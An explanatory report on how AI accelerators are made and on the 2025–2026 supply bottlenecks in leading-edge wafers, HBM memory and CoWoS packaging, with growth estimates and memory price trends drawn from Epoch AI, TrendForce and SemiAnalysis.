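# Semiconductor supply bottlenecks and how fast AI chip manufacturing can grow

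## What does it take to make an AI chip?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. Running an AI model consists mostly of multiplications and additions. An accelerator does a huge number of these at once, whereas an ordinary processor works through a varied list of instructions. AI companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres. Leaders of most of the large AI companies have said they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a research group that tracks AI hardware.

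An AI chip consists of one or more processor dies (a die is a single rectangle of patterned silicon), several stacks of memory, and a package that wires them together. Different factories make these parts, often in different countries, and the parts are assembled only near the end of production.

### Design and masks

Designers start with a list of what the chip should do and develop it into an abstract model of the circuit. They then use design software to turn the model into a physical layout, a map of every transistor and wire. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes an iterative process in which engineers simulate the design, scan its code for errors and mathematically prove parts of the logic correct before finalizing it.

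Nvidia and most other chip designers own no factories. They send their layouts to a company that runs fabs, the factories that make chips on wafers, and that company is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Each layout has to suit one manufacturing process, whose rules the fab supplies in a design kit. If TSMC is fully booked, a designer would therefore have to redo much of the physical design before a competitor could make the chip.

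Next, specialists turn the layout into photomasks, plates that act as stencils for light. Each carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Light spreads as it passes through very fine gaps, so engineers distort the pattern to make it print the intended shape.

### Processing the wafer

A wafer is a disc of extremely pure silicon, 300 millimetres across for advanced chips. The fab processes the whole disc at once, so each step works on dozens of large dies or hundreds of small ones.

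A fab makes chips by repeating a cycle of steps on a wafer. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through the photomask onto the resist. The fab develops the resist, much like a photograph, which leaves gaps where the pattern should be. Chemicals or plasma etch away the material under the gaps. The fab then washes off the remaining resist and repeats the cycle with the next film and mask.

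A lithography layer is one patterned level of the chip, printed from its own mask and lined up with the levels beneath. The first layers form the transistors, and later layers form the metal wiring that connects them. Between layers, other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat and clean it. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps before it is finished. Leading-edge fabs need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, to print the layers with the finest features. Older and cheaper lithography machines print the rest.

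Names such as "3-nanometre" refer to a generation of the whole manufacturing process, not to a length on the chip. TSMC calls its 3-nanometre family N3 and its newer 2-nanometre family N2. Accelerators sold in 2025 were made with N3 or the older 5-nanometre family, N5.

### Yield and testing

A speck of dust or a slight misalignment at any step can ruin a die. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work, and it depends heavily on die size. Suppose 20 defects land at random on a wafer. If the wafer holds 60 large dies, the defects spoil about 17 of them, for a yield of 72 percent. If it holds 240 dies of a quarter the size, the same defects spoil about 19, for a yield of 92 percent. These numbers come from the textbook formula *Y = e^(−AD)*, where *Y* is the yield, *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Real defects tend to cluster, so real yields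 differ from the formula, but larger dies still have lower yields.

AI processors are among the largest dies made. Epoch AI puts yields in the most advanced processes at 50 to 85 percent, with larger dies lower in the range. To reduce the loss, some designers split the processor into two or more smaller dies and join them in the package. Raising yield also adds capacity without new construction, since a fab that goes from 60 to 72 percent gets a fifth more working chips from the same wafers.

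Test equipment checks each die, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and only the good dies go on.

### Memory, packaging and servers

Meanwhile, a memory company makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking several dies of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, and joining them with vertical connections that run through the silicon. A stack placed beside the processor can supply it with data far faster than memory elsewhere on the circuit board. Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of HBM. HBM uses more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM.

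HBM stacks from different makers are not freely interchangeable, because the chip designer has to approve each maker's product before it can be used in accelerators. Kwon (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that SK hynix had trouble with signal timing in HBM4, the newest generation. Customers' approval came late, and the company switched some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime.

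Advanced packaging connects the processor and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer with dense, short wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. Intel's alternative, EMIB, uses small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer.

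Packaging comes late in production, so failures are expensive because the processor and all the memory already attached to it are scrapped. Epoch AI assumes that 95 to 99 percent of packages succeed in the mature variant of CoWoS, and somewhat fewer in the more complicated variant used for Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

Finished packages undergo final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages. Contract manufacturers, such as Taiwan's Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then mount them on boards, build the boards into servers and fit the servers into racks. After delivery, the accelerators can't be used until a data centre has the space, cooling and electricity to run them.

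### How few firms there are

The economist Akimitsu (2026) gathered market shares for most of these steps in *Artificial Intelligence*. *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026) gives newer figures for memory from the market researcher Counterpoint.

| Step | Leading firms | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three largest | 74% | Akimitsu |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | Over 66% of AI computing capacity, late 2025 | Epoch AI |
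| Blank silicon wafers | Five largest | 90% | Akimitsu |
| Fab equipment of all kinds | Five largest | 70% | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Processor wafers, 5 nm and below | TSMC | About 90% of capacity | Epoch AI |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33% and 18% of revenue, second quarter of 2026 | Jie |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% | Akimitsu |

Some of these numbers depend on what one counts. Akimitsu cites 86 percent for the leading accelerator firm, well above Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. Part of the gap probably comes from chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Grunewald and Phenicie, for instance, leave Google's TPUs out of their estimate of 80 to 95 percent because Google rents them out rather than selling them. Nvidia's share is only about half when measured by the number of chips.

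TSMC's dominance is likewise greatest at the leading edge. Across all contract chipmaking, including older processes, it took 72.5 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9 percent for Samsung and 5.4 percent for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre-class products on the market early that year. Neither yet makes AI processors in anything like TSMC's volume.

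The table's ranking of the three HBM suppliers is not settled. Kwon reports that the investment firm Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate that Samsung's HBM revenue overtook SK hynix's in the third quarter of 2026, at $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion.

Akimitsu also measures how concentrated the steps are using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Design software scores 2,030 and advanced packaging 8,100. HBM scores about 3,900, based on the shares in the table. With so few firms at each step, the world's capacity at any one of them depends on what one to three companies decided to build.

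### The scarcest input sets output

An accelerator can ship only when a processor, a full set of memory and a place on the packaging line are all available for it. None can stand in for another. For a chip with one processor die and eight HBM stacks, the arithmetic is:

*finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies, HBM stacks ÷ 8, package places)*

In a hypothetical month, each processor wafer holds 60 dies, of which 70 percent work. Each packaging wafer holds 15 packages, of which 95 percent work. The memory makers deliver 320,000 stacks, enough for 40,000 chips.

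| Case | Good dies | Memory sets | Package places | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 processor wafers, 2,000 packaging wafers | 42,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 28,500 |
| Half as many processor wafers again | 63,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 28,500 |
| Half as much packaging again instead | 42,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 38,000 |

In the second case, the fab makes 500 more wafers, but no more accelerators ship and 33,000 working processors sit in storage. In the third, 50% more packaging raises output by only a third, because memory then becomes the bottleneck.

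Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor wafers. A separate Epoch calculation gives 87 percent for packaging and 10 percent for wafers. The other wafers went into phones, PCs and networking equipment, so an AI company short of processors could outbid a phone maker for existing capacity, which is called reallocation. AI chips already used nearly all packaging and HBM capacity, so there was no similar pool to reallocate.

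The rule applies to a fixed design, but designers can change how much of each input a chip uses. One B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, enough for more than three of Nvidia's older H100s at 80 gigabytes each, so the same supply of memory can make more chips if each uses less. Companies can also draw on stockpiles for a while when an input is short. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes in its model that about half of the portion meant for GPUs is HBM bought ahead of need.

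### Wafers, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Factory capacity is measured in **wafers per month**, the number of discs a plant can process. This measure doesn't include how many working chips the discs yield, or what kind. Analysts estimate that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the company shipped about 325,000 processor wafers a month from its 3- and 5-nanometre families in the last quarter of that year. You can't tell much from these figures about whether CoWoS capacity or processor wafers were scarcer, because CoWoS wafers hold interposers rather than processors, and most of the processor wafers were for products other than AI.

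The **H100-equivalent** measures computing power. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* defines it as the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do each second, divided by the figure for one Nvidia H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU equals about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so a million of them count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs totalling 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. A fab that switches to a better chip design can therefore add computing power without processing more wafers. Wafer output can also rise without adding computing power. In the second case of the invented month, wafer output rose by half and computing power did not change. Because the unit is based on specifications, a chip that has to wait for its memory, or for data from neighbouring chips, does less useful work than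 its rating implies.

A **gigawatt of AI compute** is the amount of hardware that draws one gigawatt (a billion watts) of electricity in a data centre. One accelerator at full load draws about 1,000 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring a site's total to roughly twice the rating of its chips, so a one-gigawatt data centre holds about 500,000 accelerators. Published figures differ in how much of this equipment they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the 15 million H100-equivalents sold by chip designers by January 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts for the chips alone, or about 670 watts each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 1,100 watts each, because the conversion includes servers and other computing equipment. The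 computing power in a gigawatt also depends on how efficient the chips are. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its older A100, so an operator that replaced A100s with B200s could triple a site's computing power on the same electricity supply.

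## How fast is the supply of AI chips growing, and what has held it back?

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You give this estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026). It covers only new chips, not the total stock of computing power, which includes chips sold in earlier years.

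Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The apparent slowdown could reflect a gap between chip generations. Nvidia has started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but according to Epoch AI it had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

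### How Epoch AI counts the chips

Chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes its database, which tracks the flagship chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with quarterly revenue, splits it among chip types using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. It then multiplies the number of chips by their rating to get H100-equivalents. The figures for Amazon and Huawei are rougher. Epoch AI calls some of the Amazon figures speculative and warns against taking its error margins for Huawei too literally.

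The next step is to fit a trend. For an earlier estimate, based on sales since 2022, Epoch AI used the equation

*ln S = a + bt*

where *S* is the number of H100-equivalents sold in a quarter and *t* is the time in years. A straight line on this logarithmic scale means that sales grow by the same factor, *e^b*, every year. The result was 3.3-fold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It is higher than the October figure probably because it includes the surge of 2023.

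The sales data behind the earlier estimate also make it possible to separate growth in the number of chips from growth in their power. Adding up all five companies' sales for two quarters gives:

| | First quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 1.75 million | 2.70 million | 1.34× |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.53 | 1.44 | 1.95× |
| H100-equivalents sold | 0.92 million | 3.89 million | 2.61× |

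The total grew at close to the rate in the October estimate. The number of chips rose by only a third a year, while the power of the average chip nearly doubled.

Some of that doubling came from a change in the mix of chips. In early 2024, Google and Amazon were still shipping over 600,000 small chips a quarter, each rated at about a fifth of an H100. Newer chips are also physically larger. A B200 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, but it has two large processor dies instead of the H100's one, so each die provides only about a quarter more computing power than an H100's.

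### Wafers, AI's share and computing power per wafer

Because bigger chips use more silicon, it helps to split growth by wafer instead of by chip:

*computing power sold = wafers made × share of wafers used for AI × computing power per AI wafer*

The growth rates of the three factors multiply. If fabs process 20 percent more wafers, AI's share of them rises by half, and each AI wafer provides 40 percent more computing power, supply grows to about 2.5 times its previous level (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.4).

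Making more wafers requires new machines and usually new buildings. AI's share of wafers can rise much sooner, since that only requires reallocating existing production, but it can't exceed 100 percent. Computing power per wafer rises when designers improve the chip, the fab raises its yield, or production moves to a denser process.

Several of these changes often happen together. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and the total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Venkat Somala and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The average chip was therefore about 21 percent more powerful. That increase came from Google's move to a newer design.

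Measuring supply in H100-equivalents leaves out improvements in memory and networking speed. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate by Jason Li that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The useful output of new chips may therefore be growing faster than their rated speed.

### How the bottleneck moved

The scarcest input for AI chips has changed about once a year. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) then used nearly all of the output of CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology. Later in 2025, after TSMC added packaging capacity, high-bandwidth memory became scarcer because newer accelerators needed much more of it. Leading-edge logic wafers, from which the processors are made, were less of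 a constraint because AI companies could outbid phone and PC makers for them. In 2026 these wafers also became a bottleneck, and memory remained scarce.

The evidence for 2025 comes mainly from Epoch AI's estimate that these designers used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of packaging and HBM but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI calculated each share by dividing the designers' use by world supply, and neither figure is public.

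Epoch AI estimated the amount used by multiplying the number of chips sold by what each chip contains: its die area, gigabytes of HBM and share of a packaging wafer. It allowed for yield and added the parts that Nvidia and AMD had put into inventory. It estimated the supply of processor wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million by dividing TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre process families by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up to include other fabs. For the supply of HBM it used Micron's estimates of the market's size in dollars, and for packaging it used analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity.

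The fab makes a processor die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before. Supply is growing fast enough for this lag to matter, so Epoch AI compared chips sold in 2025 with the supply of parts some weeks earlier. For packaging, this gave 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. The same capacity estimates give about 645,000 for the calendar year, but using that figure would understate AI's share.

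Because prices, yields and delays are all uncertain, Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. Epoch AI set a lowest, most likely and highest value for each input. Each run calculates the shares using values drawn from these ranges, with values near the most likely one chosen more often. For example, in one run a packaging wafer might hold 15 packages, of which 95 percent work, so a million chips would need about 70,000 wafers. In another, it might hold 16 packages with a yield of 98 percent, and the same number of chips would need about 64,000. Epoch AI reports the median of all the runs and the range that contains the middle 90 percent.

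That range covers only the uncertainty in the values that Epoch AI entered. If the analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity are all too low, for instance, the simulation will overstate AI's share no matter how many times it runs.

A high share also doesn't always prove a shortage. For packaging, Epoch AI compared use with capacity, so a share above 90 percent means the lines were nearly full. For HBM, it compared purchases with the size of the market, which shows who bought the memory but not whether its makers could have produced more. Better evidence of an HBM shortage is that all three major suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026.

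### Why packaging expanded so quickly

TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity. Epoch AI relied on these estimates from the trade site SemiWiki and from TrendForce:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6× |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9× |

Capacity therefore grew almost fivefold in two years. Taiwan News reported that TSMC's total advanced packaging capacity could exceed 150,000 wafers a month in 2026. That total includes SoIC, a method of stacking dies, so it can't be compared directly with the table. If the forecast was about right, CoWoS capacity probably no more than doubled in 2026.

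A CoWoS interposer is much easier to make than a processor because it has wiring but no transistors, only a few layers, and features coarse enough for older lithography machines. TSMC could therefore expand packaging without waiting for more EUV machines. Packaging equipment also tends to have shorter delivery times than the most advanced fab equipment.

TSMC could also send some of the work elsewhere. DIGITIMES's *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* reports that the packaging contractors ASE and Amkor were expanding this kind of packaging, as was UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that specializes in older processes. DIGITIMES's *TSMC's CoPoS equipment set for mid-2026; overseas suppliers shake up Taiwan firms* reports that orders were gradually spilling over from TSMC to packaging contractors because CoWoS was in short supply.

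Some of the largest buyers have turned to packaging suppliers other than TSMC. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), reports that Nvidia turned to Amkor to package H200 chips meant for China. Google and Amazon have adopted Intel's EMIB packaging to different degrees. An AI company that is short of N3 processors has no comparable alternative, because its design is tied to TSMC's process.

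In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS packaging as tight but easing, and noted that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its supply of processor wafers could fill. The easing was brief or limited. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS was still in short supply late in the third quarter. *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (Voltgrid News, 2026), citing Counterpoint figures, also reports that AI demand for packaging and advanced processes exceeded supply that quarter. One possible reason is that TSMC raised its N3 output faster than expected, and every additional AI processor needs packaging.

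### The N3 shortage

TSMC began selling N3 wafers in 2023, mainly for phone processors (Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek) and PC processors (Apple and Intel). Most AI chips still used the 5-nanometre family. The main AI designers then all moved to N3 within a short period. Google's TPU v7 was in production in 2025, and Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin followed in 2026. AMD had been using N3 since the MI350X.

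The servers around these chips also need N3 wafers. Nvidia's Vera, the central processor that works alongside Rubin, uses N3 throughout. So do some of the switches and optical-link signal-processing chips that connect accelerators.

TSMC had raised N3 capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). Capacity could reach 180,000 by early fourth quarter, two to three months ahead of market expectations, according to TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026).

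Some of the increase came from existing factories. TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre lines to N3, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026). It has also moved some N3 process steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, but they did not expect TSMC to meet demand fully for another two years, because it lacked the cleanroom space for more machines.

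The size of the shortage is hard to estimate because customers who fear missing out have a reason to ask for more than they will need. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked in July 2026 that he believed what every customer told him, but "You put all the truths together, it's not the truth." TSMC also talks to its customers' customers and makes its own estimate of demand. Prices are a better sign of scarcity, since buyers have to pay them. TechNode reports that TSMC was planning to raise N3 prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of 2026.

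### How much reallocation is left

Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures include the central processors and networking chips that go with AI accelerators.

These figures are not comparable with the 12 percent in Epoch AI's study, which covered only accelerators from four designers and measured them against the 3- and 5-nanometre families together. Sixty percent of about 165,000 N3 wafers a month is roughly 100,000, or about 30 percent of the 325,000 wafers a month that TSMC shipped from both families at the end of 2025. Blackwell chips, which use the 5-nanometre family, would add to this share. Even so, AI could use most of TSMC's N3 wafers but only a minority of its advanced wafers overall.

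If AI's share of N3 rises from 60 to 86 percent, AI chips get about 1.43 times as many wafers, even if TSMC makes no more in total. Raising the share from 86 to 100 percent would multiply AI's wafers by another factor of about 1.16, but phone and PC makers would have to give up N3 completely. When the supply of AI computing power is growing 2.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.16 in about two months. Once AI has all of N3, growth there has to come from more wafers or more computing power per wafer.

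Most of the wafers that AI companies could still take in 2026 were for phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues put the phone makers' N3 wafers at 437,000 for the year and calculated what AI companies could do with some of them:

| Phone wafers moved to AI | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | About 0.1 million | About 0.3 million |
| 25 percent | About 0.7 million | About 1.5 million |

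The 1.5 million TPUs would amount to about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than the five companies in Epoch AI's database sold in the third quarter of 2025. Phone makers might give up some of these wafers without being outbid. Expensive memory is pushing up phone prices, and in March Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10 percent in 2026. But the extra processors would be little use without enough HBM and packaging.

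The limit of 1.16 applies only to N3. Converting more 5-nanometre lines would increase the number of N3 wafers but leave fewer wafers for products that still use the older process. N2 could also provide more wafers to reallocate. TrendForce reports that N2 output was on track to approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Taiwan News relayed a report that Apple had reserved over half of the initial capacity. Phone makers that move to N2 free up N3 wafers for AI companies. When AI chips move to N2, their designers can try to outbid phone makers there too. AMD has already chosen N2 for the computing dies of its MI400.

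### Substrates, circuit boards and optical parts

Shortages of less expensive parts, such as substrates and optical parts, can also delay shipments. A substrate is a small layered board that connects each chip package to the server's circuit board. Optical parts turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over longer distances. Epoch AI's component estimates exclude networking and other rack-level equipment, so a shortage of optical parts would not appear in them.

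Demand for optical parts depends on the number of accelerators and how much data each one exchanges. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of network capacity for links outside its own group of chips. Some of the signal-processing chips for these links also use N3, so using more wafers for accelerators could leave fewer for those chips.

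## Why is memory slow to catch up?

DRAM makers earned about 4.7 times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier but shipped only about 4 percent more memory, according to Counterpoint figures cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold. The makers had no empty cleanrooms for new machines, and they were using a growing share of their wafers for HBM, which yields far fewer bits per wafer.

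### How HBM is made

A DRAM die stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. To make HBM, the maker also etches thousands of deep holes into each die and fills them with copper. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimetre thick and the copper is exposed. Each filled hole is now a vertical wire through the die, called a through-silicon via.

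The maker stacks 8 or 12 of the thinned dies on a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. Thin dies warp and crack easily, and one bad die or joint can ruin the stack. If each layer succeeded 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of 8-layer stacks and 89 percent of 12-layer stacks would work. At 97 percent per layer, those figures would drop to 78 and 69 percent.

HBM's benefit is speed. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, compares HBM4 with DDR5, the current standard for PC and server memory. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections. Each carries about 10 billion bits a second, so the stack supplies roughly 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5 along the same stretch of the processor's edge would supply 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, at most a twentieth as much. An accelerator with ordinary DRAM could have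 more memory capacity, but its processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. AI companies could sell slower, cheaper service on such chips, but Patel doubts that they will, because the customers who pay most want fast answers.

### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio could approach four with HBM4. The vias and the wide interface take up space that could hold memory cells, and failed stacks waste good dies. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, the previous generation. Nvidia also wants each connection to run at about 11 gigabits a second, which memory makers find hard to achieve at acceptable yields.

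Suppose the makers process 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM, each holding one unit of memory, and then move 10 of those wafers to HBM:

| | Ordinary DRAM | HBM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| After, at three times the area per bit | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 |
| After, at four times | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 |

Buyers of ordinary DRAM lose 10 percent of their supply, and AI chips gain only a third or a quarter as much memory as those buyers lose.

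TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) puts HBM at 18 percent of DRAM wafers at the end of 2025, 22 percent at the end of 2026 and 30 percent at the end of 2027, but only 8, 9 and 13 percent of bits. These shares imply that a bit of HBM took about 2.5 times the wafer capacity of an ordinary DRAM bit in 2025 and will take about 2.9 times as much in 2026 and 2027. Both ratios are slightly below Chiam and colleagues' estimate, possibly because the mix still includes older HBM3E.

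If HBM goes from 22 to 30 percent of wafers in 2027, ordinary DRAM's share falls from 78 to 70 percent. Memory makers would then have to process 11 percent more wafers in total to keep the number of ordinary DRAM wafers the same.

### More memory in every AI server

HBM demand has grown faster than the number of accelerators because each one carries more memory. Nvidia's B300 has over three times as much as the H100. TrendForce expects cloud companies' in-house chips to go from 96 or 192 gigabytes to 216 or 288 in 2026.

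Forecasters disagree about how much memory Nvidia's 2027 chip, Rubin Ultra, will have. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected about four times as much as in Rubin, while in June TrendForce expected 384 gigabytes, only about a third more than Rubin has. Nvidia may have changed the design, or the forecasters may define a single GPU differently.

Memory has become the largest part of the cost of making an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from roughly half of component costs in early 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

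AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes of it, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. AI agents do much of their work on general-purpose servers, so cloud companies have been buying more memory for those too. An AI company's demand for server memory therefore competes with its demand for HBM.

### No space for new machines

The makers lost money on memory in 2023 after a glut and stopped building fabs. Patel says prices did not become really attractive until 2025, and the makers then took another three to six months to start building. Since a fab takes about two years to build, he expects little new fab space before late 2027 or 2028. IDC (2026), a market research firm, also blames deliberate restraint by makers that put profit ahead of volume.

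Lack of money no longer plausibly explains the delay. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) projects that the three makers will generate roughly $300 billion of free cash flow from DRAM in 2026, about 65 percent more than in the whole previous decade. But this money can't make up for the time that construction takes.

To increase output in 2026, memory makers are relying mainly on finer manufacturing processes, which fit more bits on each wafer. TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) forecasts only a slight rise in the number of wafers, through adjustments to existing lines. Even switching to a finer process takes work, since each new DRAM process needs some different machines and chemicals.

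Most of the large new sites are due in 2027 or 2028, according to plans the companies announced in late 2025 and early 2026:

- **SK hynix** started installing machines at its M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, in late 2025, for production in 2026. It plans to open the first fab of a new complex in Yongin in 2027.
- **Samsung** resumed construction of its fifth fab in Pyeongtaek, also in South Korea, and plans to start operating it in 2028.
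- **Micron** expects the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027.

Buying a cleanroom is quicker than building one, so Micron also arranged to buy the Tongluo P5 fab from PSMC, a Taiwanese maker of older kinds of chips. A report listed in TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) forecasts that the site will add to DRAM supply in 2027.

By July 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) described new fabs from all three makers as coming online. This can still fit Patel's later date, because a fab can open with only a fraction of its machines, and sites such as M15X were under way before the boom.

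Some ordinary DRAM is also coming from a fourth maker, China's CXMT. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 7.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 9.5 percent in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026).

### Prices in 2026, and the effect on phones and PCs

Large buyers negotiate contract prices with memory makers, usually every quarter. The table gives TrendForce's figures for ordinary DRAM. The third-quarter forecast comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) and the fourth-quarter one from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

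| Quarter of 2026 | Rise over the previous quarter | Price compared with end of 2025, from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | 2.0× |
| Second (forecast) | 58–63% | 3.1× |
| Third (forecast) | 13–18% | 3.6× |
| Fourth (forecast) | 10–15% | 4.1× |

Memory is taking up much of what cloud companies spend on AI. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will account for 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending grows by half. On those numbers, spending on memory would more than double in 2027, and spending on everything else would fall by about 9 percent. In the spring, Patel estimated a much lower share for 2026, about 30 percent.

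Phone makers are less able to pay higher prices. Patel calculates that the DRAM in an iPhone with 12 gigabytes used to cost about $50, and that a tripling of the price adds about $100, or about $150 including flash storage. Apple can absorb some of that, but makers of cheap phones have thinner margins, and memory is a larger part of their costs. In the second quarter of 2026, the price of LPDDR4X, an older type of phone memory, was set to rise by at least 70 to 75 percent, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026).

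Patel expected phone sales to fall from about 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026, and reported that Xiaomi and Oppo were halving production of low-end and mid-range models. Chiam and colleagues, at the same firm, assumed that shipments of consumer devices would fall by only 10 to 15 percent.

PC makers have had trouble getting memory at any price. In February, TrendForce (2026) found that memory inventories were falling even at the largest PC makers, which had secured allocations. By autumn, PC brands were fitting mainstream models with smaller storage drives to save money, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

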